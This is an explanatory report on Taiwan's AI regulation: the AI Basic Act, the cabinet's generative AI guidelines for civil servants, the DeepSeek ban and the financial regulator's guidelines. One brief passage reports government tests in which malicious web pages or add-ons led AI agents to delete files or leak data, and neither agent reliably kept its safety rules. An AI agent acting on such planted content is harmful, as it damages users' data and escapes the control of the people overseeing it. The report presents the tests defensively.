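# Taiwan's AI guidelines for government and finance, and the AI Basic Act

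## What legal force do Taiwan's AI guidelines have, and what does the AI Basic Act add?

Taiwan governs artificial intelligence mainly through guidelines, and departing from them does not in itself bring a fine. In August 2023 the cabinet issued guidelines on how its own agencies may use generative AI, software that writes text or makes images on request. The financial regulator published principles for banks, insurers and securities firms in October 2023 and fuller guidelines in June 2024. The AI Basic Act, a framework law of 20 articles, became law on 14 January 2026. It requires government bodies to make risk-based rules for the fields they oversee, but it also contains no penalties.

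The Executive Yuan is Taiwan's cabinet, headed by the premier. The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) drafted the 2023 guidelines for government staff and is the central authority for the Act. The Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA), set up in August 2022, handles digital industries and cybersecurity policy. It also wrote the risk classification framework that other ministries now have to follow. The framework took effect on 7 July 2026, according to the Central News Agency's *數發部公告AI風險分類框架 助各部會識別評估與應對* (2026). The Financial Supervisory Commission (FSC) regulates banks, insurers and securities firms.

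No agency leads AI enforcement in Taiwan, according to the Taiwan chapter of Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), by the law firm Lee and Li. Each regulator oversees AI in its own field, as the health ministry does for medical products.

### What a rule without penalties can do

Much of this material is not legally binding because of the Administrative Procedure Act, Taiwan's general law on how agencies act. Under Article 150, in the Taipei City Government's copy of the law, an agency can issue orders that bind the general public only if a statute authorizes it to, and it must cite that authority. Under Article 158, an order that restricts people's rights without such a basis is void. An agency therefore cannot create a punishable duty by issuing a guideline on a use of AI over which it has no statutory power.

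Under Articles 159 to 161 of Taiwan's Administrative Procedure Act, a superior agency can issue internal rules to lower agencies, and a chief can issue them to staff. These rules have no direct legal effect on outsiders, but once properly issued they bind the issuing agency, the agencies below it and their officials. Guidelines for civil servants can therefore have force inside government, though how much depends on their wording. The Executive Yuan presented its 2023 guidelines as a reference, which is weaker than an order.

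Agencies usually use administrative guidance (行政指導) with industry. Article 165 defines it as advice, assistance, recommendation or another method without legal compulsion, by which an agency urges specific persons to do something or refrain from it. Under Article 166, the agency must stop at once if the addressee clearly refuses, and it may not treat the addressee unfavourably for refusing. Article 167 requires the agency to disclose the purpose and content of the guidance and who is responsible for it. If the addressee asks for this in writing, the agency must provide it unless that is especially difficult.

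The Ministry of Justice has clarified how agencies may use guidance and what its limits are. In letter (89) 法律字第041289號 (2000), it answered a question about the central bank's plan to introduce new rules on bounced cheques by guidance. The ministry treated guidance as a voluntary and flexible instrument that an agency can use under the general powers in its founding law, without express statutory permission. The agency must still respect equality, proportionality, good faith and the protection of legitimate expectations. Letter 法律字第10503514710號 (2016) concerned a local government that asked people to sign undertakings before a land expropriation. The ministry wrote that guidance has no legal effect, that informal agreements made in the course of it are not binding, and that it may not contradict mandatory law.

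The words "specific persons" in Article 165 fit a letter to one bank better than guidelines for a whole industry, but in practice agencies read them broadly. The Fair Trade Commission (1996), the competition regulator, has its own rules for such guidance, which allow it to guide enterprises in general and to continue guiding the others if some refuse. The commission also tells its staff to write "suggest" or "please note" instead of words such as "should".

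An industry association writes self-regulatory rules for its members and files them with the regulator, so a firm is directly subject to them through its membership. The FSC classes its 2024 guidelines as administrative guidance. According to Chambers, it encourages associations to include the main points in their own rules and advises firms without such rules to follow the guidelines directly.

Guidelines without the force of law can still have consequences, most directly through contracts. If a buyer writes a guideline's terms into a contract, a supplier that ignores them is in breach. Article 19 of the Basic Act now requires agencies to assess the risks of their own AI, and Baker McKenzie, a law firm, advises companies that sell to the public sector to have model documentation and test results ready. Within government, an official who disregards a binding internal rule can be disciplined.

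Inspections and existing law give the guidelines force less directly. A regulator with a statutory power to inspect can ask how a firm runs its AI. It could not punish the firm for declining guidance, but the firm's answer might reveal that it broke a rule that does carry a penalty. Similarly, under the Fair Trade Commission's rules, refusing guidance is not in itself a ground for punishment, but the commission must still deal with the case on its facts and evidence.

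Courts could reach a similar result in claims for damages. Article 184 of the Civil Code requires a person who negligently harms another to pay compensation. Under Article 7 of the Consumer Protection Act, a manufacturer escapes liability only by proving that its product met the technical and professional safety standards people could reasonably expect. A claimant might cite a guideline as evidence of what a careful firm does. A firm that had ignored the guideline would then need to explain why, though the guideline would not settle the case.

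### How the Act came about

Legislators had been proposing AI bills since May 2019, according to *人工智慧基本法與智慧財產權之保護* (2026), an article on the Act and intellectual property by Chang Chung-hsin (章忠信), a law lecturer who once worked at Taiwan's intellectual property office. The NSTC published the government's first draft on 15 July 2024 and gave the public 60 days to comment, as K&L Gates reported in *Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council Has Published the Draft Bill* (2024). In February 2025 the Executive Yuan moved the bill to MODA, on the ground that the ministry was responsible for risk management and data governance.

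The legislation moved slowly through the Legislative Yuan, Taiwan's parliament. At a joint review in early August 2025, two committees settled the title, passed only three provisions and left most of the rest to talks between the party caucuses (Taipei Times, 2025). The cabinet approved its own version on 28 August. According to Lee and Li's *Draft Artificial Intelligence Basic Act Comparison*, this version went further than the NSTC draft on liability by requiring the government to establish who is responsible for high-risk AI and to provide remedies, compensation or insurance. The Legislative Yuan passed the Act on 23 December 2025, and it took effect when it was promulgated on 14 January 2026.

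The opposition parties helped shape the AI Basic Act. The Kuomintang and the Taiwan People's Party voted to name the NSTC as the competent authority. The ruling Democratic Progressive Party, which lacks a majority, objected that basic laws traditionally name none, as Focus Taiwan reported in *AI Basic Act passed, tries to balance AI promotion with social welfare* (2025). Legislators also insisted on a national AI strategy committee under the premier, although the cabinet thought existing coordination between ministries was enough. The committee held its first meeting on 23 June 2026, according to the Central News Agency's *卓榮泰定調主權AI 應用涵蓋教育醫療金融司法* (2026). The resulting division of labour is slightly awkward, since the NSTC holds the title of central authority while MODA, which had steered the bill, does much of the practical work.

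### Who must do what

The duties below come from the official Chinese text, the Office of the President's *人工智慧基本法* (2026).

| Article | Who carries the duty | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | NSTC, local governments, sector authorities | The NSTC is the central authority and local governments are the local ones; each sector authority handles matters in its own field |
| 4 | Government as a whole | Follow seven principles when promoting AI |
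| 11 | Government as a whole | Support AI development and improve its rules; where rules conflict, give priority to new technology and services, within the principles |
| 16 | MODA | Promote a risk classification framework and help ministries write rules |
| 16 | Sector authorities | Write risk-based rules under that framework, help industries draft their own codes, and restrict or ban unlawful uses |
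| 17 | Government as a whole | Settle liability for high-risk uses and set up remedies, compensation or insurance |
| 18 | Government, for the laws and measures in its charge | Bring them into line within two years, by January 2028 |

The seven principles of Article 4 are sustainability and well-being, human autonomy, privacy and data governance, security and safety, transparency and explainability, fairness and non-discrimination, and accountability. Autonomy includes allowing human oversight, privacy includes collecting as little data as possible, and transparency includes suitable disclosure or labelling of what an AI system produces. The principles apply to the government when it promotes AI, so a bank with an opaque credit model breaks no duty of its own under Article 4.

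Article 11 is the most contested of these provisions. Where rules on AI conflict with other rules, it gives priority to the interpretation that favours new technology and services, provided that interpretation respects the seven principles. The NSTC's 2024 draft contained a similar clause, and the Taiwan Association for Human Rights warned at the time, in *The Fundamental Law of Artificial Intelligence is a castle in the air*, that it could give the Act precedence over data protection, financial supervision and medical device law. The cabinet's bill had no such clause, but legislators added it.

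Chang doubts that the enacted clause can do so. Taiwan's general statute on legislation gives a special law priority over a general one and makes no exception for basic laws, so a copyright or banking statute should still prevail in its own field. Chang also finds the text muddled because it calls for the government to "provide" fair use, when only the legislature and the courts can decide what counts as fair use of a copyrighted work. If Chang is right, Article 11 matters mostly where an existing rule gives an agency discretion. But the wording also allows the association's reading, and a court may have to decide.

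Article 16 of the AI Basic Act could lead to rules with more legal force than the guidelines. Under it, sector authorities "shall" write risk-based rules, but only as needed to manage AI risk in their field, and they judge what is needed. The article also does not make clear whether those rules can bind firms. The Judicial Reform Foundation, a legal reform group, objected to the equivalent clause in the 2024 draft, arguing that a basic law is the wrong place to authorise binding regulations. Given Articles 150 and 158 of the Administrative Procedure Act, a ministry that wants enforceable duties would be safer basing them on a statute it already administers, such as banking or medical device law. The same applies to bans, because Article 16 requires authorities to restrict or prohibit harmful uses "in accordance with laws and regulations", which refers them to powers in other laws.

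Article 17 doesn't name an agency to handle the work on liability, so someone in government has to take it up first. The article exempts research and development before actual use, but the exemption ends once developers test a system in a real environment or use the results to supply a product or service. This limit partly addresses the Judicial Reform Foundation's earlier fear that companies would avoid responsibility by calling a system experimental.

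One sentence in Article 5 comes closest to regulating firms directly. It requires clear cautions or warnings on any product or system that a sector authority, after consulting MODA, finds to be a high-risk application. The Act does not specify who must attach the warnings and sets no fine for omitting them. Chambers therefore reads the Act as placing no obligations on the private sector.

Article 18 gives the government until January 2028 to make, amend or repeal rules where existing ones do not conform to the Act or none covers the matter. Until then, the central authority for the sector, in consultation with the NSTC, fills gaps by interpreting the Act itself. Officials therefore have a good deal of discretion for two years, under principles that lack detail.

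### The dispute over a basic law without penalties

The case for a framework law starts with how fast AI changes. Kuo Jung-chin (郭戎晉, 2025), in *人工智慧全面監管時代來臨？*, examined the European Union's AI Act, which sorts systems into four risk levels and regulates them accordingly, and questioned whether one comprehensive statute is a good tool. Such a law may fit its subject badly or have unintended side effects. It also faces the Collingridge dilemma, in which regulators know too little about a young technology to write good rules, and by the time they know enough, the technology is hard to change. A framework law lets the FSC deal with credit scoring and the health ministry with diagnostic software, each at its own pace.

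Chang groups Taiwan's approach with those of the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore, and contrasts them with those of the European Union and South Korea, whose statutes carry penalties. MODA's *AI 應用發展人權影響評估報告*, a human rights assessment that the legislature requested when it passed the Act, stresses that the Personal Data Protection Act and the Employment Service Act still apply to firms when AI is involved.

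Critics reply that the Act postpones the most difficult decisions. The Judicial Reform Foundation compared the 2024 draft to a train that could accelerate but had no brakes. It complained that the draft named no competent authority, set no deadline for reviewing laws, and provided only that ministries "may" classify risks. Articles 2, 18 and 16 of the enacted text address these three complaints respectively, at least on paper.

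The AI Basic Act does not meet the foundation's main demand, for rights that people can enforce. While the parties were still negotiating, the foundation's essay *Is Anyone There?* objected to "seven vague principles" and asked for clear bans on certain uses, as well as rights to an explanation of automated decisions and to opt out of them. A basic law can include enforceable rights. The foundation points to Taiwan's Educational Fundamental Act, which recognises students' rights and obliges the government to provide remedies when someone infringes them.

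Chang, who approaches the Act from a copyright perspective, reaches largely the same conclusion and argues that its greatest flaw is the absence of basic rights for people affected by AI, rather than the absence of penalties. That criticism seems stronger than the one about penalties, because ministries can use fines in the statutes they already enforce and the legislature can add more. But a loan applicant rejected by an algorithm can invoke nothing in the Act against the bank, and the data protection and employment laws that MODA cites do not meet the demand for a general right to an explanation.

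The AI Basic Act leaves much to later rules, including how to regulate medical AI. In *醫療領域人工智慧之規範模式選擇*, High Court judge Liao Chien-yu (廖建瑜, 2026) writes that medical device law assumes a product stays the same after sale, while a diagnostic system may keep learning from new patients. Liao found that Taiwan had passed the Act without systematically working out how to regulate such systems. Until it does, a hospital that wants to know who is liable for a changed diagnosis must rely on existing liability law and on whatever interpretation the health ministry and the NSTC agree on.

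## What may government employees do with generative AI?

Civil servants in Taiwan may use generative AI for most routine work if they keep confidential and personal information out of it and check what it produces. The central government wrote these rules in 2023, after local governments began adopting OpenAI's ChatGPT. According to the Taipei Times, Taoyuan planned that spring to use ChatGPT in its residents' hotline, and Tainan had built a teaching aid with it. Lee Kun-tse (李昆澤), a Democratic Progressive Party legislator, mentioned at a committee meeting that Italy had banned ChatGPT over privacy and asked whether Taiwan would bar its civil servants from using such tools.

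Audrey Tang (唐鳳), then the digital minister, answered that Italy had since lifted its ban and that the NSTC was compiling a guidebook with two main principles. Staff would have to carefully check AI-generated content before submitting it, because a chatbot can make up plausible falsehoods. Agencies could prevent leaks of personal data by running AI offline, on servers they fully controlled. The final text included both ideas.

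The NSTC presented a draft on 18 July 2023 and posted it on the government's public participation website, and the cabinet approved the guidelines on 31 August. The Taipei Times reported that they took effect the next day, but a later MODA handbook for agencies gives their issue date as October 2023. The Executive Yuan (2023) still called the text a draft on the day it was approved, so the cabinet probably didn't formally issue it until October. On 31 August, Premier Chen Chien-jen (陳建仁) also told all ministries to write their own rules to suit their work, and told the NSTC to revise the guidelines when necessary.

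### What the ten points require

The guidelines have ten short points. The first sets out their purpose, which is to avoid harm to national security, privacy and other interests when agencies use generative AI. Li Chih-chiang (李志強, 2026), head of the ethics office at Taiwan's intellectual property office, discusses the others in *淺析使用生成式AI應行注意之法律風險*, an article on the legal risks of generative AI.

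The official in charge of a task must make the final professional judgement on the risks of anything the AI produces, and may not let it replace their own thinking, creativity or dealings with people. Officials must write classified documents themselves, without generative AI. They may not enter confidential information, personal information or anything their agency has not agreed to release into these tools, or ask questions that could involve classified business or personal data.

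Closed models that an agency runs on its own premises are an exception to these limits. Li defines this as an environment inside the agency that does not connect to or exchange data with outside networks. Once the agency confirms that the system is secure, staff may use it according to the classification level of the document or information.

The limits on confidential information cover more than documents marked secret. Taiwan's document-handling manual separates state secrets, which have three grades, from ordinary official secrets, and Li counts more than 2,300 laws, regulations and internal rules that concern the latter. Information can also be secret without an express rule, and Li's examples include a person's vehicle registration, criminal record and border crossings. An official who pastes such a record into a public chatbot therefore risks prosecution for leaking official secrets.

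The other points are addressed mainly to agencies:

- Agencies may not fully trust AI output. They may not base an administrative act directly on unconfirmed output or make it the sole basis for a decision.
- They must "appropriately" disclose that they use generative AI as an aid in their work or services.
- They must follow the rules on cybersecurity, data protection and copyright, and may write internal rules of their own.
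- They must require winning bidders for government contracts to take note of the guidelines and to obey the agency's internal rules.
- State enterprises, public schools, administrative corporations and government-funded foundations may apply the guidelines to themselves.
- Public bodies outside the Executive Yuan may use them as a model.

The guidelines require contractors to "obey" only the agency's own rules, so an agency that has written none has little to enforce against them.

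### Three tasks

An official may use a public chatbot to draft a press release based on published statistics, since all the input is public, but must then check the figures and the wording. The agency should disclose the use of AI. The guidelines do not define "appropriate" disclosure, so the agency could put a line under the release or a general notice on its website.

Another example is a reply to a resident whose letter gives a name, an address and details of a welfare claim. The official may not paste in the letter. It would be safer to ask for a general template and add the details by hand, or to use a closed model that the agency has approved. If the reply also refuses the claim, an official has to confirm the facts and the reasons before the agency sends it.

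The last case is a classified memo. The official may not use a public chatbot to write it, but the rules on closed models are less clear. The ban on using AI to write classified documents includes no exception, but a separate exception allows the use of closed models according to classification level. On a strict reading, the official could use a closed model to search classified files but not to draft the memo. Taipei City is less strict and directs staff who need AI for confidential documents to the city's own systems or offline ones.

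The national guidelines also do not assign anyone to check compliance or require officials to keep a record of their prompts, so a supervisor may never learn that an official used a chatbot for a memo.

### The bar on DeepSeek

The government has been much firmer about the AI service of DeepSeek, a Chinese startup. On 31 January 2025 MODA said that government departments were not allowed to use it (Taipei Times, 2025). The ministry was worried about data crossing the border and leaking. On 3 February Premier Cho Jung-tai (卓榮泰) said the ban would cover all government agencies (Garcia, 2025). A week later the digital minister kept the ban in place but planned to evaluate the model's capabilities (TVBS News, 2025).

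The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *DeepSeek Prohibited in Government Agencies to Prevent Cybersecurity Risk* bases the ban on principles that the Executive Yuan announced in 2019 to restrict products that endanger national cybersecurity. The principles cover central and local agencies, public schools, state enterprises, administrative corporations and public venues, including those that contractors run. The authorities in charge of particular industries must also ensure that critical infrastructure providers and government-funded foundations comply.

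A public school may therefore choose whether to apply the Generative AI Guidelines, but it must follow the ban on DeepSeek. The ban applies whatever the prompt contains, so an official may not use DeepSeek even to summarise a published report. DeepSeek's models can run offline, which would remove the worry about cross-border data, but the ministry's statement makes no exception for offline use.

The restriction is still an executive measure, and the ministry's statement mentions no fine for breaking it. It relies on the cabinet's authority over the administration and on the review of suspect products. That review depends partly on suppliers, who often hold the component lists that officials need. In June 2026 the government's cybersecurity agency introduced a declaration that contractors must sign when they provide such information, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *第25次主管會議紀錄*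 (2026), the minutes of a management meeting.

### How agencies filled in the details

Taipei City's guidelines include much of what the national text lacks. The city government issued the *臺北市政府使用人工智慧作業指引* on 9 September 2024 and told its agencies to follow it. The document covers all kinds of AI, bans some uses and sorts the rest into three levels of risk.

| Level | Examples | Main conditions |
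|---|---|---|
| Banned | Entering confidential data into outside systems; letting AI decide on residents' rights or score residents without human review | Secure city-run or offline systems may handle confidential data |
| High | Chatbots for the public; documents that affect residents' rights; facial recognition with a legal basis or prior consent | For documents, the official checks and edits, a supervisor reviews and the city discloses the use of AI |
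| Medium | Press releases, public notices and job advertisements | The official checks and edits, and a supervisor reviews before release |
| Low | Internal emails; summaries and translations of public documents | The official compares summaries and translations with the original |

Taipei's guidelines also specify what the city must disclose when it publishes something it made with AI, including the vendor, model and version. For the press release in the example above, a Taipei official would also have to state that staff had checked and edited the text. Staff must register for AI tools with their work email, so that the city keeps the records, and should opt out of data collection where possible.

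The official then fills in a checklist, recording which system they used, what data went in and where it came from, whether the task involves a banned use, and whether the result directly affects residents' rights. The official also enters a risk level and signs with their name and job title. This creates a record that someone could inspect later, which is an improvement on the national text. But officials rate the risk of their own work, and the guidelines don't make anyone responsible for auditing the forms.

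Taipei's rules on personal data are less clear. The guidelines list entering residents' personal data into generative AI as a high-risk use, which implies that staff may sometimes do it. Elsewhere they tell staff to remove identifying details first, or to use a model the city runs offline. An official who read only the risk levels could easily miss these conditions.

The Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) found that most existing rules were principles or prohibitions that gave agencies little help in running an AI project. Its handbook, *公部門人工智慧應用參考手冊* (2026), is more practical. It covers a project from defining the problem, through data, purchasing and testing, to monitoring the finished system, and includes checklists. MODA tells agencies to set measurable aims, such as cutting residents' waiting time for a reply by two days, and to begin with a small trial. It also warns them against adopting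 AI for its own sake when an ordinary program would do.

On 28 January 2026, MODA updated the December 20, 2024 edition of the handbook, adding the principles of the AI Basic Act and an explanation of AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks instead of only producing text. The 2023 guidelines fit agents poorly because they assume that an official reads the output before anything happens, but an agent may send a message or delete a file first.

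Taiwan's National Institute of Cyber Security has tested two such tools, OpenClaw and NemoClaw. It found that malicious web pages or add-ons could lead agents to delete files or leak sensitive data, according to the ministry's minutes. NemoClaw's isolation feature blocked some attacks, but neither tool reliably followed its safety rules over long periods. The institute recommends running agents in isolation and having a person approve their actions.

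On 9 June 2026 the government issued guidelines on AI skills for civil servants, and agencies are trying them out for six months. The official summary describes three roles: policy staff who plan and supervise AI projects, developers who build systems, and general staff who use AI in daily work. Everyone starts with the same course on risk, ethics and public values. Officials can then earn certificates, including ones from companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, and add them to their personnel records.

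The government has compulsory training as well as the skills guidelines. Since January 2026, each civil servant has had to complete 20 hours of work-related courses a year, including three hours on AI. The government's personnel agency has set a higher target of six hours on AI, which it counts when it assesses agencies' personnel work. Course hours don't measure whether an official would recognise a confidential record before pasting it into a chatbot.

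### Article 19 and its deadlines

Article 19 of the AI Basic Act makes part of this a legal duty. Agencies must assess the risks of the AI they use, plan how to respond to those risks, and write rules of use or internal controls suited to the work. Such rules are optional under the 2023 guidelines, which use "may" where the Act uses "shall".

The duty is also broader, because Article 19 covers all kinds of AI. For example, the interior ministry uses machine learning on more than 150 million records to find the 1% of older people most in need of help, according to MODA's handbook. The Generative AI Guidelines barely apply to that system, because it ranks people and doesn't generate content. But Article 19 requires the ministry to assess the system's risks, such as overlooking someone whose records are incomplete.

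Article 19 sets no deadline, but Premier Cho told a cabinet meeting on 21 May 2026 that agencies at all levels must complete a risk assessment by July and put internal control rules in place within a year, the Taipei Times reported. Cho was probably counting from the date the Act took effect, since July is six months later. The internal rules would then be due by mid-January 2027. If the year runs from his statement, they are due by May 2027.

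It is not publicly clear whether agencies finished their assessments in July. Neither Article 19 nor Cho's instruction, as reported, requires agencies to publish the results, and no collection of the results appears to be available. A resident who wants to know how an agency judged the risks of its chatbot may have to ask the agency.

The government has published other assessments that are easy to confuse with these. The Ministry of Digital Affairs released its human rights assessment on 22 March 2026, within the legislature's three-month deadline, along with reports on children and young people and on gender, according to its *AI Impact Assessment*. All three are based on a questionnaire in which experts rated the likelihood and severity of various risks across society, so they do not assess any one agency's system.

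Agencies also had little official guidance on how to do the assessments. MODA published its risk classification framework only in the month they were due. An agency can use the framework's procedure for its own systems, but MODA designed it for sector authorities.

The 2023 guidelines appear to remain in force without revision. MODA's handbook still listed them as current in January 2026, and nothing seems to have replaced them since. Agencies now writing their internal rules therefore have national guidance on chatbots but must work out for themselves how to control systems that rank people or act on their own.

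## What does the financial regulator ask of banks, insurers and securities firms?

The FSC expects financial firms to take responsibility for the AI they use, including systems they buy, and to apply stricter controls where a mistake would do more harm. Its principles of 17 October 2023 and guidelines of June 2024 carry no penalty. Industry associations have since written much of the advice into rules for their members, and the two insurance associations can fine companies that break theirs.

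### The 2023 principles

Many financial firms already used AI when the FSC wrote the principles, but hardly any used generative AI. In May 2023 the FSC surveyed 175 financial institutions and found that 63 used AI, according to its *金融業運用人工智慧(AI)之核心原則與相關推動政策* (2023). That is 36%, although the document gives the figure as 47%. Firms used AI for customer service, automated investment advice, money-laundering checks and reading scanned documents.

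A separate FSC questionnaire in April 2023 found no institution using generative AI in its business or internal work. Two planned to, and 80 institutions and related bodies were considering it. Another 95 had restricted their employees' use, for example by blocking ChatGPT on the company network. All these figures predate the principles, so they are a baseline and don't show what firms do now.

The six principles cover governance, fairness, privacy, security, transparency and sustainability. The FSC drew much of this from foreign sources, including the OECD's 2019 AI principles, the European Union's draft AI Act and guidance by financial regulators in the United States, Singapore and South Korea. A 2021 paper from the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, had an especially clear influence. It separated customer-facing AI from internal tools, and treated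 a chatbot as low-impact and credit scoring as high-impact. The FSC used the same examples in its 2024 guidelines.

The principles also borrow from the NSTC's draft guidelines for civil servants. A financial firm's staff must control the risks of generative AI output, and the firm must appropriately disclose when AI deals directly with consumers.

The FSC added eight supporting policies. It promised to issue guidelines, keep its regulations up to date, develop AI tools for its own supervision, exchange views with foreign regulators and encourage firms to develop AI. It would also review how firms use AI and carry out special inspections if necessary, have industry associations write their own rules, and supervise the fair treatment of customers. The inspections and the association rules do the most to make firms follow the principles.

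### The 2024 guidelines

The FSC published a draft of the guidelines on 28 December 2023, took comments for 60 days and issued the final text on 20 June 2024. The *金融業運用人工智慧(AI)指引* (2024) covers almost every kind of financial firm, from banks and payment companies to futures traders and insurance brokers. Its wording is softer than that of the principles, because it mostly uses 宜, which is closer to "it is advisable to", where the principles mostly use 應, "should" or "shall". Firms may choose cheaper methods that achieve the same purpose.

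The FSC defines an AI system as one that learns from large amounts of data, using machine learning or related algorithms, to imitate human learning, thinking and reactions. Such a system might predict, decide, plan or communicate. Generative AI is an AI system that produces content resembling what people create, such as text, images, audio, video or code. A credit scorecard that learns from past loans meets the definition of an AI system, but one whose points staff set by hand probably would not.

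The guidelines divide the life of a system into four stages: planning and design, data collection and input, model building and validation, and deployment and monitoring. A bank that buys a finished product may go through only the last stage. It should then work out which risks it can monitor itself and agree in the contract who monitors the rest.

Firms judge the risk of each use themselves, by six factors:

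- whether the system serves customers directly or has a major effect on operations
- how much personal data it uses, especially raw or sensitive data
- how far it replaces human decisions
- how complex it is
- how deeply and widely it affects people inside and outside the firm
- how complete the remedies are for people it affects

The FSC advises firms to keep fuller records of higher-risk systems, monitor them more often and have them approved at a more senior level. A firm can bring in an independent auditor if it lacks the expertise to check such a system itself.

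Before hiring an outside supplier, a firm should check the supplier's expertise and consider how much it already depends on that supplier. The contract should cover each side's responsibilities, what the firm can do if the system performs badly, how customer data will be protected, and how to move data or systems elsewhere when the contract ends. The supplier should also keep records of its work.

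This advice on dependence concerns only the individual firm. The central bank's annual financial stability report, *金融穩定報告* (2024), listed concentrated outsourcing and herd behaviour among the ways AI could affect the whole financial system. A bank cannot tell from its own contracts how many rivals rely on the same supplier, so only a regulator is well placed to monitor this shared dependence.

Each of the six chapters applies one of the principles.

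| Principle | Main advice in the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | Decide who is responsible for each system; keep a list of models, including old versions; test before launch and keep validating; train staff |
| Fairness and human-centred values | Identify groups the system could disadvantage; compare results between groups; match human oversight to the effect on customers |
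| Privacy and customers' rights | Collect only necessary data; tell customers when AI provides a service and whether there is an alternative |
| Robustness and security | Set performance thresholds in advance; test with unexpected inputs; watch for falling accuracy; protect models, data and prompts |
| Transparency and explainability | Explain the system in plain language; write an explainability report for systems the firm develops or commissions |
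| Sustainable development | Save energy through efficient hardware and simpler models; help customers who struggle with digital services; retrain staff |

The privacy chapter contains one of the few outright prohibitions. Staff may not enter information into generative AI if customers have not agreed to provide it, unless suitable controls are in place. A closed model in a secure environment counts as a suitable control, much as it does for civil servants.

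### A credit-scoring model

A bank might train a model on past loans to predict whether an applicant will repay. The FSC gives credit scoring as an example of a use that usually carries higher risk, because the result greatly affects customers, but the bank must still weigh all six factors. Detailed income records, a complex model or automatic rejections would raise the risk, while a good appeals process would lower it. No outsider has to approve the rating, so one that is too low might go unnoticed until an inspection. The rating also doesn't determine whether the model is high-risk under MODA's framework.

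A bank is responsible for the AI models it uses, even if a software company built them. Its contract with the supplier may let it recover its losses, but the bank remains responsible to its customers. The FSC suggests putting a senior executive or a committee with authority across departments in charge of AI, and defining who is responsible at each stage.

Before training the model, the bank's staff should address bias by identifying groups that the model might disadvantage and checking whether past loan records reflect prejudice. If the bank wants to use an attribute such as age, sex or place of residence, it should consider whether the attribute is necessary and whether an alternative would work, and record its reasons. After building the model, the bank can compare the model's predictions and decisions for different groups, and it should keep checking the results after launch.

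For example, the model might approve 70% of applicants from one district and 50% from another, although both groups have similar incomes and repayment records. The bank would have to find a reasonable explanation for the gap or correct the model. The FSC lists Singapore's methods for assessing fairness among its references, but it does not set an acceptable gap or prescribe a statistical test, so two banks could reach different conclusions about the same result.

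A bank that uses AI to assess loan applications should tell applicants so, and explain what the system does, how the result could affect them and whether there is an alternative, such as assessment by a loan officer. The bank does not have to offer an alternative and can weigh the cost, the feasibility and the risk to the customer, but if it decides against one, it should consider other remedies. Rejected applicants should have a way to complain. If an applicant asks, the bank should also suitably explain what data it used and how they influenced the decision. The guidelines offer applicants more than the AI Basic Act does, but they only advise the bank and do not give applicants a right to any of these measures.

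The FSC describes three forms of human oversight. With a "human in the loop", the model only makes suggestions and a person decides. A "human in command" supervises the whole system and can decide when and how to use it. A "human over the loop", the loosest form, takes control only when something goes wrong. For uses that greatly affect customers, the FSC recommends one of the two stricter forms.

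If the bank chooses to keep a human in the loop, a loan officer approves or rejects each application. The officer must get enough information from the model to make a meaningful decision, because an officer who sees only a score can do little except accept it. Where staff cannot intervene in the decisions of a critical system, they should at least be able to shut it down safely.

An internal tool that searches the bank's manuals needs much less oversight. It makes no decisions about customers, and the FSC treats systems that only make office work more efficient as probably lower-risk. The bank should still test the tool and assign someone to look after it, but could review the tool less often and approve it at a lower level. The risk would rise if the bank added customer files to the search, since the tool would then handle personal data.

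### How association rules make the advice firmer

The FSC took the definitions of AI in its guidelines from the Bankers Association's earlier operating rules for AI, the *金融機構運用人工智慧技術作業規範*. The association's rules apply, among other cases, when AI deals directly with consumers and recommends financial products.

The life and non-life insurance associations adapted the bankers' rules and the FSC's guidelines for their own members. The FSC accepted their *保險業運用人工智慧系統自律規範* (2025) for its records on 10 April 2025. The associations wanted rules in place before the AI Basic Act and related laws were ready. Their rules cover three situations:

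- AI deals directly with consumers and affects their transactions, as when someone buys a policy online.
- AI provides a service that affects customers' transactions, such as deciding claims automatically.
- AI has a major effect on the insurer's operations.

Several points that the FSC only recommended became duties for insurers. Under the guidelines a firm "may" put a senior executive or committee in charge of AI, but an insurer must do so. An insurer must also tell consumers when they are dealing with AI, and write an explainability report for any system it develops or commissions. Before launching a service that the rules cover, it must assess matters such as data governance, security and consumer protection, and get the opinions of its security, compliance and risk departments. Offering customers a choice about whether to use AI is still only a recommendation.

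The insurers' association can send a written correction to an insurer that commits a minor breach of its rules. For a serious breach, its board can approve a fine of NT$50,000 to NT$200,000. The fine is small for a large insurer and comes from the association rather than the state. Insurers must also include the rules in their internal controls and regularly audit compliance, which may matter more because it leaves records that an FSC inspector could examine. It is less clear what penalty, if any, a bank faces for breaking the Bankers Association's rules.

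Outsourcing has a firmer legal basis. An insurer that outsources AI work involving its licensed business or customer information must follow the FSC's outsourcing requirements. According to the insurers' 2026 amendment, the FSC issued these requirements as a regulation on 31 December 2025 and then repealed the less formal directions they replaced. The amendment only updates the references to the outsourcing rules.

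The AI rules for insurers apply to any use of a kind they cover, whether the system is fully automatic, partly automatic or only an aid to a human decision. Insurers therefore cannot avoid the rules by having an employee approve each result. The associations explained this in a set of answers for their members, *保險業運用人工智慧系統自律規範問答集* (2026), which the FSC noted on 2 February 2026. The amount of human involvement can still affect how strict the controls need to be.

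The answers also explain when an insurer counts as the developer of a system and must therefore keep technical records. An insurer that builds a system on a commercial model such as GPT, Gemini or Claude is the developer if it controls how the system runs, what its key functions are and when versions change. An insurer that buys a finished product and only adjusts basic settings does not count as the developer. If an employee uses an ordinary AI subscription that is not connected to the company's systems, the rules do not count this as the insurer using an AI system. An employee could therefore use such a chatbot to help assess a claim without these rules applying, although data protection law would still apply.

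Securities firms had some relevant rules before the FSC published its principles. Firms that give automated investment advice must check that their algorithms are logical and accurate, review them periodically and have a special committee oversee them. In September 2022 the FSC also accepted industry rules against deepfakes (convincing fake images or recordings). Under these rules, a firm that verifies a customer's identity by video must add another check, such as a one-time password or a phone call.

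### The dispute over explainability

Complex models can find patterns that simpler ones miss, but it is often hard to say why they gave a particular result. In a master's thesis, Shen Yun-hsien (沈芸嫺, 2026) describes the worry that these "black box" decisions weaken consumer protection and make it harder for supervisors to hold firms to account. The Financial Stability Board, an international body, warned in 2017 that widespread use of opaque models could have unintended consequences for the financial system. But a rule requiring firms to explain every model might be impossible to follow, or might keep useful systems out of finance.

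Under the FSC's guidelines, the more important an AI system is, the more fully a firm should explain it. If a firm cannot explain a model well enough, the guidelines suggest switching to a simpler one, removing features that are hard to explain or adding human oversight. Firms may limit what they disclose about systems that detect fraud or money laundering, since criminals could use the details.

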